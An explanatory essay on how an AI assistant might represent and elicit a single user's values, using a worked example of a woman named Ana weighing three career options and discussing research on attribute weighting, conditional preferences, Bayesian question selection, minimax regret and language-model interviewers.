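The question "How important is salary to you, from 1 to 10?" has no definite answer because it doesn't specify a range of salaries. In the formula, the weight on salary is the value of going from a score of 0 to a score of 1, so it depends on which salaries get those scores. Ana could care a great deal about money and still be right to give salary almost no weight when choosing between jobs that pay within €100 of each other.

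Suppose the assistant discovers that the pay differences between Ana's three options are only half as large as it thought. On the original income scale, staying keeps its score of 0.4, but moving falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and retraining rises from 0.1 to 0.25. With Ana's average weights of 0.28, 0.36 and 0.36, retraining now has an expected utility of 0.646, staying 0.544 and moving 0.484, so moving drops from second place to last.

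Many scoring tools stretch each scale to fit the options at hand. If the assistant does this and income scores go back to 0.4, 1.0 and 0.1, it has to halve the weight on income from 0.28 to 0.14. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become roughly 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. If it leaves the income weight at 0.28, it gets the old ranking back. If Ana then turns down retraining, it will suggest moving, which is the worst of the three options by its own estimates.

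People make the same mistake when they supply the weights themselves. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments comparing three ways of asking people for weights. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. In swing weighting, the person imagines an option that is worst on everything and says how much she would value raising each concern from worst to best. In trade-off weighting, she says how much of one concern she would give up for more of another. With both of these methods, the weights changed with the range, but less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found that weights changed too little with both methods it tested.

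An assistant should always state the range of each factor in the question: "Which matters more to you, the difference between the lowest and highest salary on this list, or the difference between two and five free evenings a week?" It should also expect to correct the answer when the list changes. Even good methods give different results. In the 1995 experiments, trade-off questions produced a higher weight for people's most important concern than either of the other methods did.

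### Rankings with conditions

Ana can say "if I move, I want a garden" without using numbers. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to represent statements like this. For each feature of an outcome, the user names the other features that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of those other features' values, all else being equal. If her preference about a feature depends on three yes-or-no features, she has to give eight short rankings.

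In their first example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish and red with vegetable. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners. Fish with white comes first, then fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. The diner never said that soup matters more than wine, but it follows from "all else being equal", because the diner must prefer fish soup to vegetable soup even when both come with red wine.

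This logic can produce rankings that people didn't intend. If Ana adds that she would rather stay than move, all else being equal, it ranks staying with an unwanted garden above moving with the garden she wants. She may not have meant that; perhaps she was picturing staying in her flat and moving to a house with no garden. An assistant that uses conditional rankings should check such consequences with her before relying on them.

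The assistant can find the best outcome in time proportional to the number of features. It starts with the features that depend on nothing else, gives each its preferred value, and then moves on to the features that depend on those already set. However, *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that one type of query about such a network is NP-hard even when the dependencies contain no loops, which means that no known method answers it quickly in every case.

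But conditional rankings don't help with Ana's main decision. She wants more income, more family time and more interesting work, and each of her three options is worse than each of the others on at least one of these. Boutilier and colleagues say explicitly that their statements don't express trade-offs, and the statements also leave out risk. Later versions add the relative importance of features or attach utilities to the conditions, but the assistant then has to ask Ana for information that the original form was meant to spare her from giving.

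### Learning from choices

An assistant can learn a reward function without interviewing Ana. It watches what she does and looks for a function that would explain her behavior, usually one that assigns each step a number and adds up the numbers over time. Developers train language models with a version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and an algorithm fits a reward function to their comparisons.

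As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* explains, the usual model lets people make mistakes. The probability of a choice *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[U(*c*)])

When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. With β = 10, a family-centred Ana choosing between staying (0.68) and retraining (0.58) would stay about 73% of the time. The assistant uses the model in reverse to infer her utilities from her choices.

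To infer a person's values from her choices, the assistant has to assume something about how she makes mistakes. If it allows any pattern of error, her choices fit almost any set of values, and a 2018 result cited in the paper shows that preferring simpler explanations doesn't fix this. Even with that preference, the assistant can't rule out that she systematically picks what she likes least. The paper suggests assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so that a choice made after long thought is stronger evidence of her values than a hasty one.

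The model also handles commitments poorly. Suppose Ana promised her sister last year that she would live nearby until their father recovers. Breaking that promise would be bad because she made it, but a reward that depends only on her present situation misses this unless the designer includes past promises in the description of that situation.

Ana has also made hardly any career choices that the assistant could learn from. She may have changed jobs twice. The assistant would have to rely on other people's choices or on small ones of hers, such as which adverts she clicks, and clicks are poor evidence of what she values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts career before relationships behaves the same way whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

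### Writing it down

Language models have made it practical to store values as ordinary sentences. Developers already write principles for their models in this form, and an assistant could keep a paragraph about Ana that begins "Family comes first, as long as we can pay the mortgage." This form takes less work to produce than any other, and it is the only one Ana can easily correct herself.

Edelman and colleagues argue that unstructured text is too vague to reason from reliably. Their example is a system told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Helping could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them, and the instruction doesn't specify which. Similarly, "family comes first" might or might not rule out a job with two late evenings a week, and the assistant could interpret it differently on different days. People also write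 slogans, which can signal group membership more than any personal value. After a long conversation, it also becomes hard to distinguish what the user thinks from what the model suggested and the user didn't dispute.

Edelman and colleagues would like more structured descriptions of values, which they call thick models of value. One method they describe, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about what they pay attention to in a difficult choice. It counts only "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental" as values. Acquiring wealth doesn't qualify, so Ana's income column would have to be removed, and the interviewer would ask her what the money is for. If she answers "so that we never fall behind on the mortgage", then income above a certain level is worth little to her, and a score that rises steadily with salary is wrong. Edelman and colleagues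 concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Their objections to plain text seem strongest when a text governs a system with millions of users and nobody can ask the drafters what they meant, but Ana can explain what she meant. They expect this answer and say that follow-up questions only postpone the problem, because the assistant has no standard for when it has understood her. Ana can apply her own standard, though, if the assistant tells her what it thinks the paragraph implies about each of her three options and lets her object. It should also keep her words separate from its paraphrase.

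### What preferences leave out

The first four forms all describe preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are a poor foundation, partly because they leave out the reasons behind them. Suppose an assistant knows only that Ana prefers staying to moving. She might want to stay because her children are small, or because her father is ill and lives nearby. If a remote job with short hours came up in another town, she would be interested in the first case but not the second, and the assistant couldn't tell which case applied.

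Defenders of preferences can partly answer this objection by using the preferences a person would have if she were well informed and free of addiction or pressure. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must still decide what counts as well informed or as pressure, and can't do so from the preferences alone. They add that nobody can ask about every pair of options, so even choosing which comparisons to put to Ana requires some prior idea of what she might value. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, however, expects preference data to stay important because there is so much of it, and because the alternatives rely on experts and are less democratic.

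For one person's decision, the two camps differ less than they seem to. The columns of Ana's table are already crude reasons, and an assistant can add fuller ones to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Ana's table fits the first stage well but fails at the second, because it works only if she can always weigh her values against each other.

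### Hard choices

Knowing what each option would achieve doesn't always show a person which is better. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student had known exactly what each choice would achieve, he might have found neither better. That doesn't mean they were equally good. Philosophers check this with the small-improvement test. If two options are exactly equal, making one slightly better should settle the choice. So if Ana can't choose between staying and retraining, and still can't after her employer offers her another €200 a year to stay, she was not indifferent between them. Wang calls such options incommensurable. Some philosophers think these choices are hard only because the person doesn't know which option is better, but Wang describes this as a minority position.

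A weighted sum can't represent such a case, because any total is larger than, smaller than or equal to any other. Keeping every Pareto-optimal option (one that no other option beats on all concerns) doesn't identify such a case either. That method would keep a job that pays €1 a year more than Ana's present one and takes up all her evenings, although she would reject it at once.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has the best-known account of these choices. As Wang summarises her published work, a choice is hard when the reasons the world supplies run out before settling it. The two sides are roughly similar in value, but there is no fixed rate for exchanging one side's values for the other's. Chang calls such options "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Tossing a coin is never quite the right response to parity. Chang and Wang agree that a person can often resolve a hard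 choice by deliberating until she comes to prefer one side, and that this can happen without new information.

Chang therefore proposes that machines that choose for people should be able to recognise hard choices, and should stop and wait for a human when they meet one. Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she means, and that people have long relied on ordinary software that doesn't recognise hard choices. Waiting can also defeat the purpose of the system. For example, a self-driving car that handed over every hard choice would be dangerous. The alternatives Wang lists are to have the system pick arbitrarily, or to build one that can revise its own objectives until it has a preference. No current system can revise its objectives the way a person can, and one that could might be unsafe.

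Wang's objections have little force in Ana's case because she has weeks to decide and the assistant can ask her. But waiting for her answer is also an action with consequences. If applications for the course close on Friday and the assistant is still waiting on Saturday, she will have stayed in her job by default. An assistant that stops at a hard choice should therefore tell her the deadline and what will happen if she does nothing.

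### A set of weights

To stop at the right moment, the assistant needs a description that can register a hard choice. Wang suggests one based on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. In place of a single set of weights, the assistant keeps a collection *W* of all the weightings that would be reasonable for this person, and calls option *a* better than option *b* only if they all agree:

Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ > Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ for every *w* in *W*

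Ana's three weightings can serve as *W*. Each option is best under one of them, so the assistant can't rule any out. The weightings also give the correct result on the small-improvement test. Adding 0.05 to the income score for staying raises the utility of staying from 0.44 to 0.45 under the interest-centred weights, still far below the 0.74 for retraining.

The collection can still help Ana decide. If she says that no version of her would put income first, the assistant removes the income-centred weights. Retraining then scores higher than moving under both remaining weightings (0.58 to 0.44 and 0.74 to 0.60), so the assistant rules out moving.

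The arithmetic is the same as before, but the three weightings mean something different. When they had probabilities, they were guesses about one true set of weights, and another question might have revealed which guess was right. In Wang's version there needn't be a true set, and Ana could know everything about herself and still have all three. An assistant that assigns probabilities to the weightings and recommends retraining at 0.604 is treating what may be a hard choice as a gap in its own knowledge.

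Wang offers the idea as a concept and hasn't tested it. In practice, somebody has to decide which weightings are reasonable, and if they include too many, no option will ever be ruled out. The rule for dropping options also matters. Suppose Ana finds a fourth job that scores 0.5 on every concern. It is worth 0.5 under all three weightings and is never the best, but no single option beats it under all of them. The unanimity rule keeps this job, while a rule that drops every option that is never best would remove it. Keeping it seems wiser, since someone who can't settle what matters most may well want a job that is tolerable on every count.

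### Matching the form to the decision

Pigozzi and colleagues compare these languages by how much they can express, how concise they are, how well they suit the way people think and how hard they are to compute with. The right balance among these criteria depends on the decision.

If Ana's assistant is sorting 400 vacancies, it needs a description of her values that it can apply quickly and without her. A weighted sum or a few conditional rankings will do, and a reward function learned from her clicks could help to order the results. A mistake does little harm as long as she can see the filter and loosen it. When she is choosing among three options with several years of her life at stake, computing speed doesn't matter, and a single total could hide a conflict she ought to know about. A short statement in her own words, with a set of weights, suits that decision better. The assistant can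 then show her which priorities favour each option and leave the weighing to her.

The assistant should rely on a description of her values only as far as she can check it. She can see the results of a learned reward function but can't inspect the function itself, so the assistant should never remove a career from her list because of it. A weight of 0.6 is also hard for her to judge, so the assistant should restate it as a trade: "This means you'd give up €6,000 a year to be home for dinner twice more each week. Is that right?" If she still can't tell, the assistant should drop the number and go back to her own words.

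## Choosing which questions to ask

Ana will answer only so many questions before she gets tired or careless. Her assistant doesn't know whether family, interest or income matters most to her, and a well-chosen question could largely settle that in a minute. Asking a question that doesn't change the advice would only use up some of her patience.

### Five kinds of question

Most questions about preferences take one of five forms.

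| Type | A question for Ana | What the assistant learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gamble | "You can keep your job, or gamble on a new one. It will have either the best pay, hours and work on your list or the worst of all three. How likely would the best have to be before you'd gamble?" | The utility of staying |
| Trade-off | "If a job cost you one more evening a week with your family, how much more would it have to pay?" | The weight on family time compared with income |
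| Swing weighting | "Imagine a job with the lowest pay, the fewest free evenings and the dullest work on your list. Which of these would you raise to the best level first? If that is worth 100 points, what are the other two worth?" | All three weights |
| Pairwise comparison | "Would you rather take the better-paid job or retrain?" | Which of two options has the higher utility |
| Open question | "What would a good working week look like in five years?" | Concerns that may be missing from the table |

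An assistant can learn a lot from one answer to a standard gamble. For a family-centred Ana, the job with the best of everything has a utility of 0.94, the job with the worst of everything 0.20, and her present job 0.68. She should be indifferent between keeping her job and gambling on the other two when the chance of the best job is (0.68 − 0.20) / (0.94 − 0.20), or about 65%. The figure is 39% for an income-centred Ana and 27% for an interest-centred one, so the assistant could tell which she is from a single accurate answer. But few people could say whether they mean 27% or 39%. Someone who dislikes risk will also name a higher figure than her weights imply, and the assistant could mistake her caution for attachment to her job.

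Questions about trade-offs are closer to what Ana already thinks about. To give up 0.1 on the family-time scale, a family-centred Ana would want 0.3 more on the income scale, while an income-centred Ana would want only about 0.03, so even a rough answer would show which description fits her better. With swing weighting, a family-centred Ana would raise family time first. If she gives that 100 points, she should give income about 43 and interesting work 33. Income gets more points than interesting work, even though their weights are the same, because her options differ more in pay.

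Pairwise comparisons require the least effort from the person making the decision. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference, since nobody says "I like this film 0.4 much". People find comparisons easier than giving numbers, and their answers are usually more consistent over time.

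The drawback of pairwise questions is that each answer reveals little. In the method that Zintgraf and colleagues set out to improve, the person compares two options, and the next question compares the winner with a new option. Seeing seven options this way takes six comparisons, and if the same option wins every time, the system learns nothing about the order of the other six. Alternatively, the person can insert each new option into a ranked list, where six comparisons between neighbours put all seven in order. In tests with simulated users and with people, Zintgraf and colleagues found that ranking produced better models of utility than pairwise questions did, and that people liked it more. Ranking does take more thought at each step, because the person has to find the right place in the list.

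Zintgraf and colleagues' system uses active learning, choosing each question based on the answers so far. It started with the assumption that the person cared equally about every objective. This greatly improved its early guesses but hindered later ones, so they recommend dropping the assumption after the first few questions. They also limited the questions to options the person could really have, because an impossible option could raise false hopes and waste a question. The imaginary jobs in the standard gamble and swing weighting are a weakness by this criterion.

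An open question gives Ana a natural chance to bring up her father's illness if nobody has thought to include it in the table, even though her answer won't give the assistant a number to put in a formula.

### Turning answers into probabilities

People make mistakes when they compare options, so one answer shouldn't settle the matter. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use a standard model of such answers called the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that someone chooses *a* over *b* is a logistic function of the gap in utility:

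P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(*a*) − U(*b*)]))

If the two options have equal utility, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. As the difference in utility grows, the probability that they choose the option with higher utility approaches 100%. This is the earlier model of noisy choice applied to two options, and β again measures the person's reliability.

Suppose β is 10 and the assistant asks Ana whether she would rather move or retrain. She says she would rather move. A family-centred Ana puts moving at 0.44 and retraining at 0.58, so she would give this answer only about 20% of the time. The same goes for an interest-centred Ana, who also prefers retraining by 0.14. An income-centred Ana would say "move" about 98% of the time. Bayes' rule combines these figures with what the assistant believed before:

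P(*w* | answer) = P(answer | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(answer)

Here *w* is a set of weights. P(answer) is the sum of P(answer | *w*) × P(*w*) over all sets of weights, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Ana's weights | Before | Chance of answering "move" | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family-centred | 0.40 | 0.198 | 0.079 | 0.22 |
| Interest-centred | 0.40 | 0.198 | 0.079 | 0.22 |
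| Income-centred | 0.20 | 0.978 | 0.196 | 0.55 |

The expected utility is now 0.65 for moving and 0.51 for retraining, so one answer has reversed the recommendation. That answer hasn't ruled out the other two possibilities, and later answers could reverse the recommendation again.

The size of the change depends heavily on β. The same answer would raise the probability that Ana is income-centred to 0.94 if β were 30, but to only 0.32 if β were 3. The assistant can't observe β directly, and if it overestimates how reliable Ana's answers are, it will mistake a passing mood for a settled priority.

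### What a question is worth

The expected value of information is how much better, on average, the decision becomes once the person has answered a question. For a question *q*,

EVOI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × max EU(*d* | *y*) − max EU(*d*)

where *y* runs over the possible answers and each maximum is over the options *d*. The assistant works out what it would recommend after each answer, averages the results, and subtracts what it can expect without asking.

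Suppose for now that Ana answers yes-or-no questions without error, and the assistant asks whether income comes first. There is a 20% chance that she says yes, in which case the assistant recommends moving, which is worth 0.76 to her. If she says no, the family-centred and interest-centred possibilities are equally likely, and retraining is the best option, worth 0.66. The average is 0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.680. Without the question, the average is 0.604, so the question is worth 0.076.

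| Question | If yes | If no | Value | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does income come first? | Move, 0.76 | Retrain, 0.66 | 0.076 | 0.72 bits |
| Does family come first? | Stay, 0.68 | Move, 0.653 | 0.060 | 0.97 bits |
| Does interest come first? | Retrain, 0.74 | Stay, 0.613 | 0.060 | 0.97 bits |

The last column measures, in bits, how much each answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty about Ana's weights. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. An answer that is "yes" with probability *p* carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits, which is largest when yes and no are equally likely. The question about income is worth more than those about family and interest, even though those two score highest on this measure, because it can reveal the one case in which retraining would be a bad mistake. Knowing whether Ana is family-centred or interest-centred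 matters less, since retraining suits her fairly well either way.

If the assistant knew Ana's weights for certain, it could always recommend her best option, for an average of 0.720. Full knowledge is therefore worth 0.116, and questions about these weights can't be worth more than that.

The advantage of asking about income first disappears if the assistant can ask a follow-up. Two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify Ana's weights, so any sensible pair gains the full 0.116. Starting with family lets the assistant stop after one question 40% of the time, compared with 20% for income, so it asks an average of 1.6 questions instead of 1.8. Starting with family or interest is the better plan if each question reduces utility by less than about 0.067. If the reduction is larger, the assistant should ask only about income. Choosing the best single question each time, as many systems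 do, can therefore lead to a worse interview than planning ahead, which Boutilier's POMDP formulation was meant to allow.

Choosing questions by expected information gain still makes sense when a system doesn't know what decisions it will face. Handa and colleagues do this for a system that has to predict people's choices among news articles it hasn't seen yet. Ana's assistant, however, knows her three options, so it can work out which uncertainties would affect its advice.

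Every question is worth less if Ana sometimes answers wrongly. "Move or retrain?" is a noisy way of asking whether income comes first, since only an income-centred Ana prefers moving. With β at 10, its value falls from 0.076 to 0.052. The value of "Stay or retrain?", which only an interest-centred Ana would answer with "retrain", falls from 0.060 to 0.038.

Ana may also find a question hard because it asks her to settle everything at once. The logistic model doesn't account for this, because in it a question is hard only when the two options have similar utilities. According to the formula, the best thing to ask Ana is which of the three options she likes most, since a faultless answer would be worth the full 0.116, but she came for help because she can't answer that. A question about a smaller trade, such as one evening a week against a certain amount of pay, is worth less in theory but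 more likely to get an answer she is confident in.

### When to stop

The assistant should ask another question only if the expected gain outweighs the burden on the user. Once Ana has said that income doesn't come first, the assistant would recommend retraining, with an expected value of 0.66. If it also asked whether family comes first, it would recommend either staying, at 0.68, or retraining, at 0.74, depending on her answer. The expected gain from asking is a further 0.05.

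To apply the rule, the assistant needs both amounts on the same scale. With Ana's average weights, a gain of 0.076 is worth as much as a rise of 0.27 in her income score, or about 30% of the pay gap between retraining and moving. That is worth far more than a minute of her time. For someone choosing a film, the same gain might not justify the minute. In a major decision, the time a question takes is likely to matter less than fatigue, which makes later answers worse, and distress, if the question is about something painful.

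*VISTA* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to a user's values from a few survey answers, has a different stopping rule. After each answer, the system updates its estimate of the user and scores each remaining question by how much information it would provide about the responses the system ultimately has to predict. This score comes closer to measuring a question's value for a decision than a score based on information about the person's values in general. The system stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of that user's best initial score, so some users answer more questions than others.

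A rule like this doesn't require anyone to estimate the value of the user's time, but it also doesn't account for the stakes. If a designer uses the same fraction everywhere, the system will keep asking questions about a choice of newspaper as readily as about a choice of career. For Ana, the assistant should set the threshold according to how much a wrong recommendation would harm her.

### Deciding without probabilities

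These calculations all depend on the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which are the assistant's guesses. The minimax regret rule doesn't need them. Regret is the utility lost by taking an option instead of the best one available. The assistant finds the largest regret each option could cause and recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Ana's weights | Stay | Move | Retrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
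| Family-centred | 0 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Interest-centred | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Income-centred | 0.28 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Worst regret | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Under this rule, the assistant recommends moving. Ana can lose at most 0.24 by moving, whichever weights are really hers, whereas she could lose 0.38 by retraining. Retraining still has the higher expected utility, because the assistant thinks there is only a 20% chance of the 0.38 loss.

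The case for minimax regret is strongest when the probabilities mean little. Ana makes this choice only once, so she can't rely on bad luck averaging out, and she has no way to check the assistant's 20% estimate. If she faces a hard choice of the kind Wang describes, there may also be no true set of weights for the assistant to estimate.

The rule has two serious weaknesses, though. First, it ignores evidence about how likely each possibility is. If ten careful answers had reduced the chance that Ana is income-centred to 1%, the assistant would still advise her to move unless it dropped that possibility altogether. Second, the rule can reverse its ranking of two options when a third disappears. With all three available, staying has a lower worst regret than retraining (0.30 against 0.38). If the better-paid job goes to someone else, the worst regret is still 0.30 for staying but falls to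 0.10 for retraining, so retraining now ranks higher even though neither option has changed.

Expected utility seems the better rule once the assistant has real evidence about Ana, with minimax regret as a useful check. When the two rules favour different options, the assistant should find the possibility that causes the difference and ask about it. Here, that possibility is that income matters most to Ana. Both rules favour moving if she says it does and retraining if she says it doesn't.

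The assistant can also use minimax regret to choose questions. The lowest worst-case regret it can guarantee her is 0.24 before it asks anything. This falls to 0.10 after the less helpful answer about income and to 0.14 after the less helpful answer about family, but stays at 0.24 after the less helpful answer about interest. The family and interest questions have the same expected value, but someone worried about the worst case would ask about family before interest.

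### Language models as interviewers

These methods work only after somebody has listed the person's concerns and scored the options, but a language model can start without the list or the scores. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote its own questions, read people's answers in ordinary language, and then predicted their choices. This method, called generative active task elicitation, was meant to let people say anything, as they can in a written instruction, while basing each question on earlier answers, as active learning does.

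Each of the experiment's 388 participants spent up to five minutes with one method in one of three domains. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles they would want to read, when they would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a program should accept. Depending on the group, it asked people to judge examples it had invented, to answer yes-or-no questions, or to answer open ones. Other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. In the article domain, other groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or for variety.

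Li and colleagues found that asking questions worked better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings, or 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every domain. The advantage over the comparison methods was statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

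For email addresses, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions with the written paragraphs than with no information. This could be chance, but some participants had described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Ana could make the same mistake when she writes that money doesn't matter to her. An assistant could help her notice by showing her a job with a specific salary.

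Li and colleagues suggested adding an explicit measure of uncertainty to free-form questions, and Handa and colleagues did so in a system called OPEN. A language model first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The system starts with a wide range of possible weights for each feature, wider for those the model ranks higher. From the 990 possible comparisons between two options with two features each, it then picks the one with the highest expected information gain. The language model turns this comparison into an ordinary question with example articles, and the system uses Bayes' rule to update the weights after each answer.

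About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose between New York Times articles in 15 pairs. The study measured how much each version's predictions improved and how early. OPEN did best overall. When GPT-4 made the predictions itself from the same questions and answers, it did worse than the Bayesian calculation. When GPT-4 chose the pairwise questions, the Bayesian calculation had less information and also did worse. People who saw the computed comparisons as bare lists of features, without the language model's translation, gave much less useful answers.

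However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than pairwise ones, including those OPEN had computed. The Bayesian calculation couldn't use open answers, so nobody tested it with them. The experiment therefore gives better support for using arithmetic to track people's preferences than for restricting people to comparisons. Handa and colleagues leave combining open questions with computed weights to future work.

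Participants also ranked the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices worse than the weights OPEN had learned, because the choices also depended on the size of each weight, which people find harder to state than the order.

Both experiments used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may keep better track of what people tell them, so the results are much weaker evidence about how large the gap is today than about how to divide the work between a language model and a calculation.

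### Questions that make people reflect

The methods so far aim to learn as much as possible from each answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to improve the answers themselves by helping people think. Their method, interactive-reflective dialogue, begins with a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The person says whether each one fits a value such as respect, and why. A language model then guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider. She replies and can revise her explanations. Next, the system shows her the example it classifies with the least certainty, where its probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful" are closest. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples for her.

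Blair and colleagues tested this with 30 people. In one study, 21 participants judged whether an agent picking apples near its neighbours' orchards behaved respectfully. Between them, they relied on 12 different features, such as whether the agent stayed on its own land or picked up litter, and only one pair of participants used the same set. In the other, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, everyone labelled 50 further scenarios. The researchers used 20 to test the predictions and up to 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

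| | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Networks trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 67–79% |
| Networks trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of answer equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection raised accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second had only nine people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Participants disagreed most about respectful behaviour, and on that task the dialogue also beat the trained networks after showing each person only four examples. They agreed more about the self-driving car, and every network did better than the dialogue there.

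The dialogue needed few examples but a lot of time, averaging over 18 minutes in the car study. Participants then labelled all 50 scenarios in about 12 minutes. At that pace, 30 labels would take about 7 minutes, and a network trained on 30 labels was up to 14 points more accurate than the dialogue. But Ana can't label 30 careers, so a method that learns from a handful of examples suits her better, even if each example takes longer.

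It's also uncertain how much of the gain came from reflection. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the comparison system as using only what people said before they reflected. If so, the full system also had more answers to work with, and extra answers of any kind might have helped. The 2025 version instead describes the comparison system as using examples from both stages but without the reflective dialogue.

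In either case, the order of events creates another problem, because everyone reflected before labelling the test scenarios. Several participants told interviewers that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, so an accurate model of their original view would have scored badly against their later labels. Li and colleagues found no overall shift in judgements among people who had answered a language model's questions, but the study compared groups, so it would not have detected individual changes that cancelled each other out.

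### Combining conversation with calculation

A conversation lets the person bring up something no designer anticipated. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a meeting scheduler that works this way. It suggests a time, the user objects in her own words, and a language model turns the objection into a constraint. A separate program then searches for the best time that fits. A user might realise that she wants a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of meetings in a row, and a form with fixed fields may have no place to enter that request. The language model's constraints closely matched versions written by human experts.

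Calculating a question's expected value can't replace this step, because the calculation includes only the answers the assistant has already considered and what it would do after each. If the assistant has never considered Ana's father's illness, it assigns no probability to hearing about it, so a question that would bring it up gets no added value for doing so. OPEN has the same limitation because its ten features stay fixed throughout the conversation.

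But a language model that chooses its own questions may not ask the ones that would change the decision. Participants in the study by Handa and colleagues complained that the chatbot repeated itself, and one felt that it had its own "agenda". *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) examines this problem by simulating how models' preferences for some kinds of information over others shape a series of questions. The simulation leaves out the wording of questions and replies, which isolates the effect of these preferences but makes the simulation less like a real interview. It also relies on the interviewing model to judge which information is worth pursuing, and people may value that information differently. In Ana's case, an assistant that favors details about her work could spend most of the conversation on them and never find out whether she can afford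 to retrain.

Written instructions can prevent some of these failures. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a comparison system in which a prompt tells a language model to ask one clear question per turn, offer a few levels to choose from, and record only preferences for which the user has given evidence. Its questions are about how to present information, such as how much detail to include, so most people could answer them without much thought. The evidence rule would suit Ana's assistant too. The prompt also tells the model to leave out of the profile anything the user says she has no strong preference about. This suits Ana's assistant less well, because the profile then doesn't distinguish those topics from ones nobody asked about. Ana's assistant should record the difference, since it doesn't need to ask about commuting if she has said she doesn't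 mind it, but may need to if she hasn't mentioned it.

Simulated users make it easy to test such systems on thousands of conversations, but they need checking against real people. Li and colleagues tried replacing their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. This worked well for articles and email addresses but failed for moral judgements. Ana's choice involves obligations to her family as well as tastes, so an assistant that did well with simulated news readers might still interview her badly.

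The assistant should begin by asking Ana two or three open questions, so that she can add or remove concerns before it calculates anything. It can then use the table to find the uncertainty that matters most, ask her about it, and check its conclusions with her. If she mentions her father at that point, the assistant should add a column for him, ask how each option would affect his care, and work out again which question to ask next.

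## Telling mistakes, indecision and real change apart

In January, the assistant asks Ana whether she would rather stay in her job or retrain, and she says stay. In June it asks again, and she says retrain. If the assistant treats the June answer as a mistake, it may keep acting on a preference she no longer has. If it treats the answer as a real change, it may help her resign because of one bad week at work.

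### Six explanations for one changed answer

| Explanation | In Ana's case | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | She was tired and misread the options | Ask again a few days later in the same words | She says "stay" |
| Framing | The assistant mentioned the course's dropout rate in January and its pass rate in June | Ask again with the other description | Her answer changes with the description |
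| Indecision | She finds neither option better | Allow "I can't decide" as an answer, then improve one option slightly | She can't decide, and the improvement doesn't help |
| New information | She has found out that the course offers evening classes | Ask what she would choose if it didn't | She says "stay" |
| Changed circumstances | Her father has recovered and needs her less | Ask what she would choose if he were still ill | She says "stay" |
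| Changed values | Interesting work matters more to her than it did | Ask her to assume that all the facts are as she believed them to be in January | She still says "retrain", and she favours interesting work in other choices too |

New information and changed circumstances produce the same result, so the assistant also has to ask whether the fact was already true in January. If the course already offered evening classes then, Ana's first answer was based on a mistake and the assistant should discard it. If her father was ill then and has since recovered, her first answer was right at the time. The assistant should keep that answer and note that it applies when her father is ill, because he could fall ill again.

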